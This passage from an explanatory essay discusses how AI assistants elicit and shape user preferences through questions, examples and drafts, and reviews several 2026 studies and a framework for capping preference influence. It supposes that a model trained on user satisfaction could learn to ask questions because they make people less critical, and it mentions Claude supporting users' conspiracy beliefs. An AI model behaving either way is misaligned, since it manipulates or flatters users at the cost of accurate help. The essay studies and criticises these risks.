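CollabLLM's simulated users had a complete goal from the start, so they could always answer the model's questions during training. The real participants had only a rough idea of what to write. One praised the model for "making you think of things you never thought of," so its questions may have helped that person form a preference as well as express one.

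Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow a distinction from economics that helps show when asking people what they prefer is enough. A shopper who wants a sweater can state a budget when asked, but may need to see examples before knowing which neckline looks best, and may have no view on viscose or lyocell until someone explains how the fabrics differ.

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of an imaginary sweater. For each feature, participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, but different people needed it for different features. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, though a participant with no opinion could have typed something just to move on.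 They didn't test whether the stated preferences predicted later choices.

In simulated shopping, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led users to the right product 57.0% of the time when they could answer any question, but only 27.7% of the time when they needed examples or explanations before they could state some preferences. None of the five models tested explained technical features without being prompted. The models showed example products but described them incompletely. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may explain more without being prompted.

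People may also want options first and a chance to use their own words later. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes 12 people who were tired of repetitive content feeds. When an AI model offered to help them explore, all 12 clicked one of its suggestions in the first round instead of typing. Four wanted to type in later rounds, once they had a direction. *DimSteer* (2026) presents a tool that shows writers ways a text could vary, such as how warm or direct it is. A writer who would not have thought to ask for a less deferential email may realize they want one when they see that control.

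Asking users what they want is enough when they already know the answer and can put it into words. Chloe could say immediately that her poem is for a child's birthday card. But Ben needs to see the memory joke, Dev can choose between drafts more easily than he can describe what he likes, and Ana needs a way to say that she doesn't mind.

### Who picks the options

The main objection to all these methods is that whoever picks the options shapes the preference. If a chatbot offers three wistful poems about goldfish, the user may come to want a wistful poem. Varying the options reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide how to vary them.

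Questions can also influence people, including how carefully they judge the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as which smart lock to buy. Half first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision, and the AI reply followed their answers. For the other half, the software picked those preferences at random. In both groups, two of the three replies broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one.

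| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

After answering questions, people got replies that suited them better, so they had good reason to accept more of them. But a lock that arrives too late is a bad recommendation even if it matches their other preferences. The people who answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant. If a developer trained a model on satisfaction or acceptance, the model could learn to ask questions because they make people less critical, even when asking doesn't make its replies more accurate.

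Within that group, people accepted 60% of replies with a fault in a part the questions had covered, and 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere. They may have trusted the assistant more on matters it had asked about. But the difference could also arise because those parts matched a preference they had just stated, while the rest of the reply did not necessarily suit them.

Li and colleagues had also tested whether interacting with GPT-4 changed the preferences themselves. They compared how people who had interacted with GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph judged the test cases, and found no overall shift. However, they compared the share of people who said yes to each case, which would have stayed the same if GPT-4's questions had pushed equal numbers of people towards yes and towards no.

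Like Plott and Slovic, Kim and colleagues distinguish discovering a preference from constructing one. They note that construction gives the model more influence over what the preference becomes, and acknowledge that DiscoverLLM simulates only discovery. If the hidden tree contains a cat, each dog the model suggests brings the simulated user closer to realizing that they want a cat, but no number of suggestions will make them want a dog.

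A real user who had no particular animal in mind might see a dog and come to want one. To an observer, this would look the same as discovering an existing preference, because in both cases the user is vague, sees a draft and says yes. A user who says that the model anticipated their thoughts may be right, or may have adopted its suggestion and now feel that they always wanted it. The choice blindness experiments suggest that this feeling is weak evidence of what the user wanted before seeing the draft.

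Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that even asking about a preference helps to form it. They propose to govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change during the interaction, depending on what the system does and how it presents information. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, but within five limits:

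- It should not set the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- The person should still endorse the result when they look back on it.
- It should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third limit bears most directly on who picks the options. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at each step as

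influence = distance between (average preferences with the system) and (average preferences under a baseline)

and would cap both the influence at any one step and the total. Suppose we score a user's taste in poems from 0 for very dry to 1 for very sentimental. Under the baseline it would stay at 0.5, but with a chatbot it moves to 0.6 and then 0.7. The influence is 0.1 and then 0.2, for a total of 0.3, so a cap of 0.25 would rule out the chatbot's behavior.

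Because this formula compares averages, it can miss strong influence. Suppose a chatbot randomly shows a user a very dry poem or a very sentimental one, and the user comes to prefer whichever kind they see. Their taste ends up at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5, the same as the baseline. The formula therefore gives an influence of zero, even though the chatbot's choice of poem decided the outcome. Comparing the full range of outcomes would avoid this.

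Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave much of it unspecified, including how to represent the different kinds of preference, how to measure the distance between them, and how strict the limits should be. They also leave open the choice of baseline, which could matter more. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For someone who wants a poem, the baseline could be writing alone, reading an anthology or using an ordinary chatbot, and each would give a different figure for the same conversation.

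The limits also depend on knowing people's preferences, which a system would have to infer from the same messages and choices that are hard to interpret. The second limit also has the problem that people may endorse a result if the system has changed their standards or beliefs. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who still believed the conspiracy theories that Claude had supported would probably have endorsed the result.

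A developer could measure some of this influence without solving these problems, using the kind of test that would distinguish Plott's account from Slovic's. Many users could make the same request to a model like DiscoverLLM and be shown randomly assigned first drafts. If, after several more rounds with a wide range of options, most users first shown a dog still wanted a dog and most first shown a cat still wanted a cat, the first drafts would have determined much of what users wanted.
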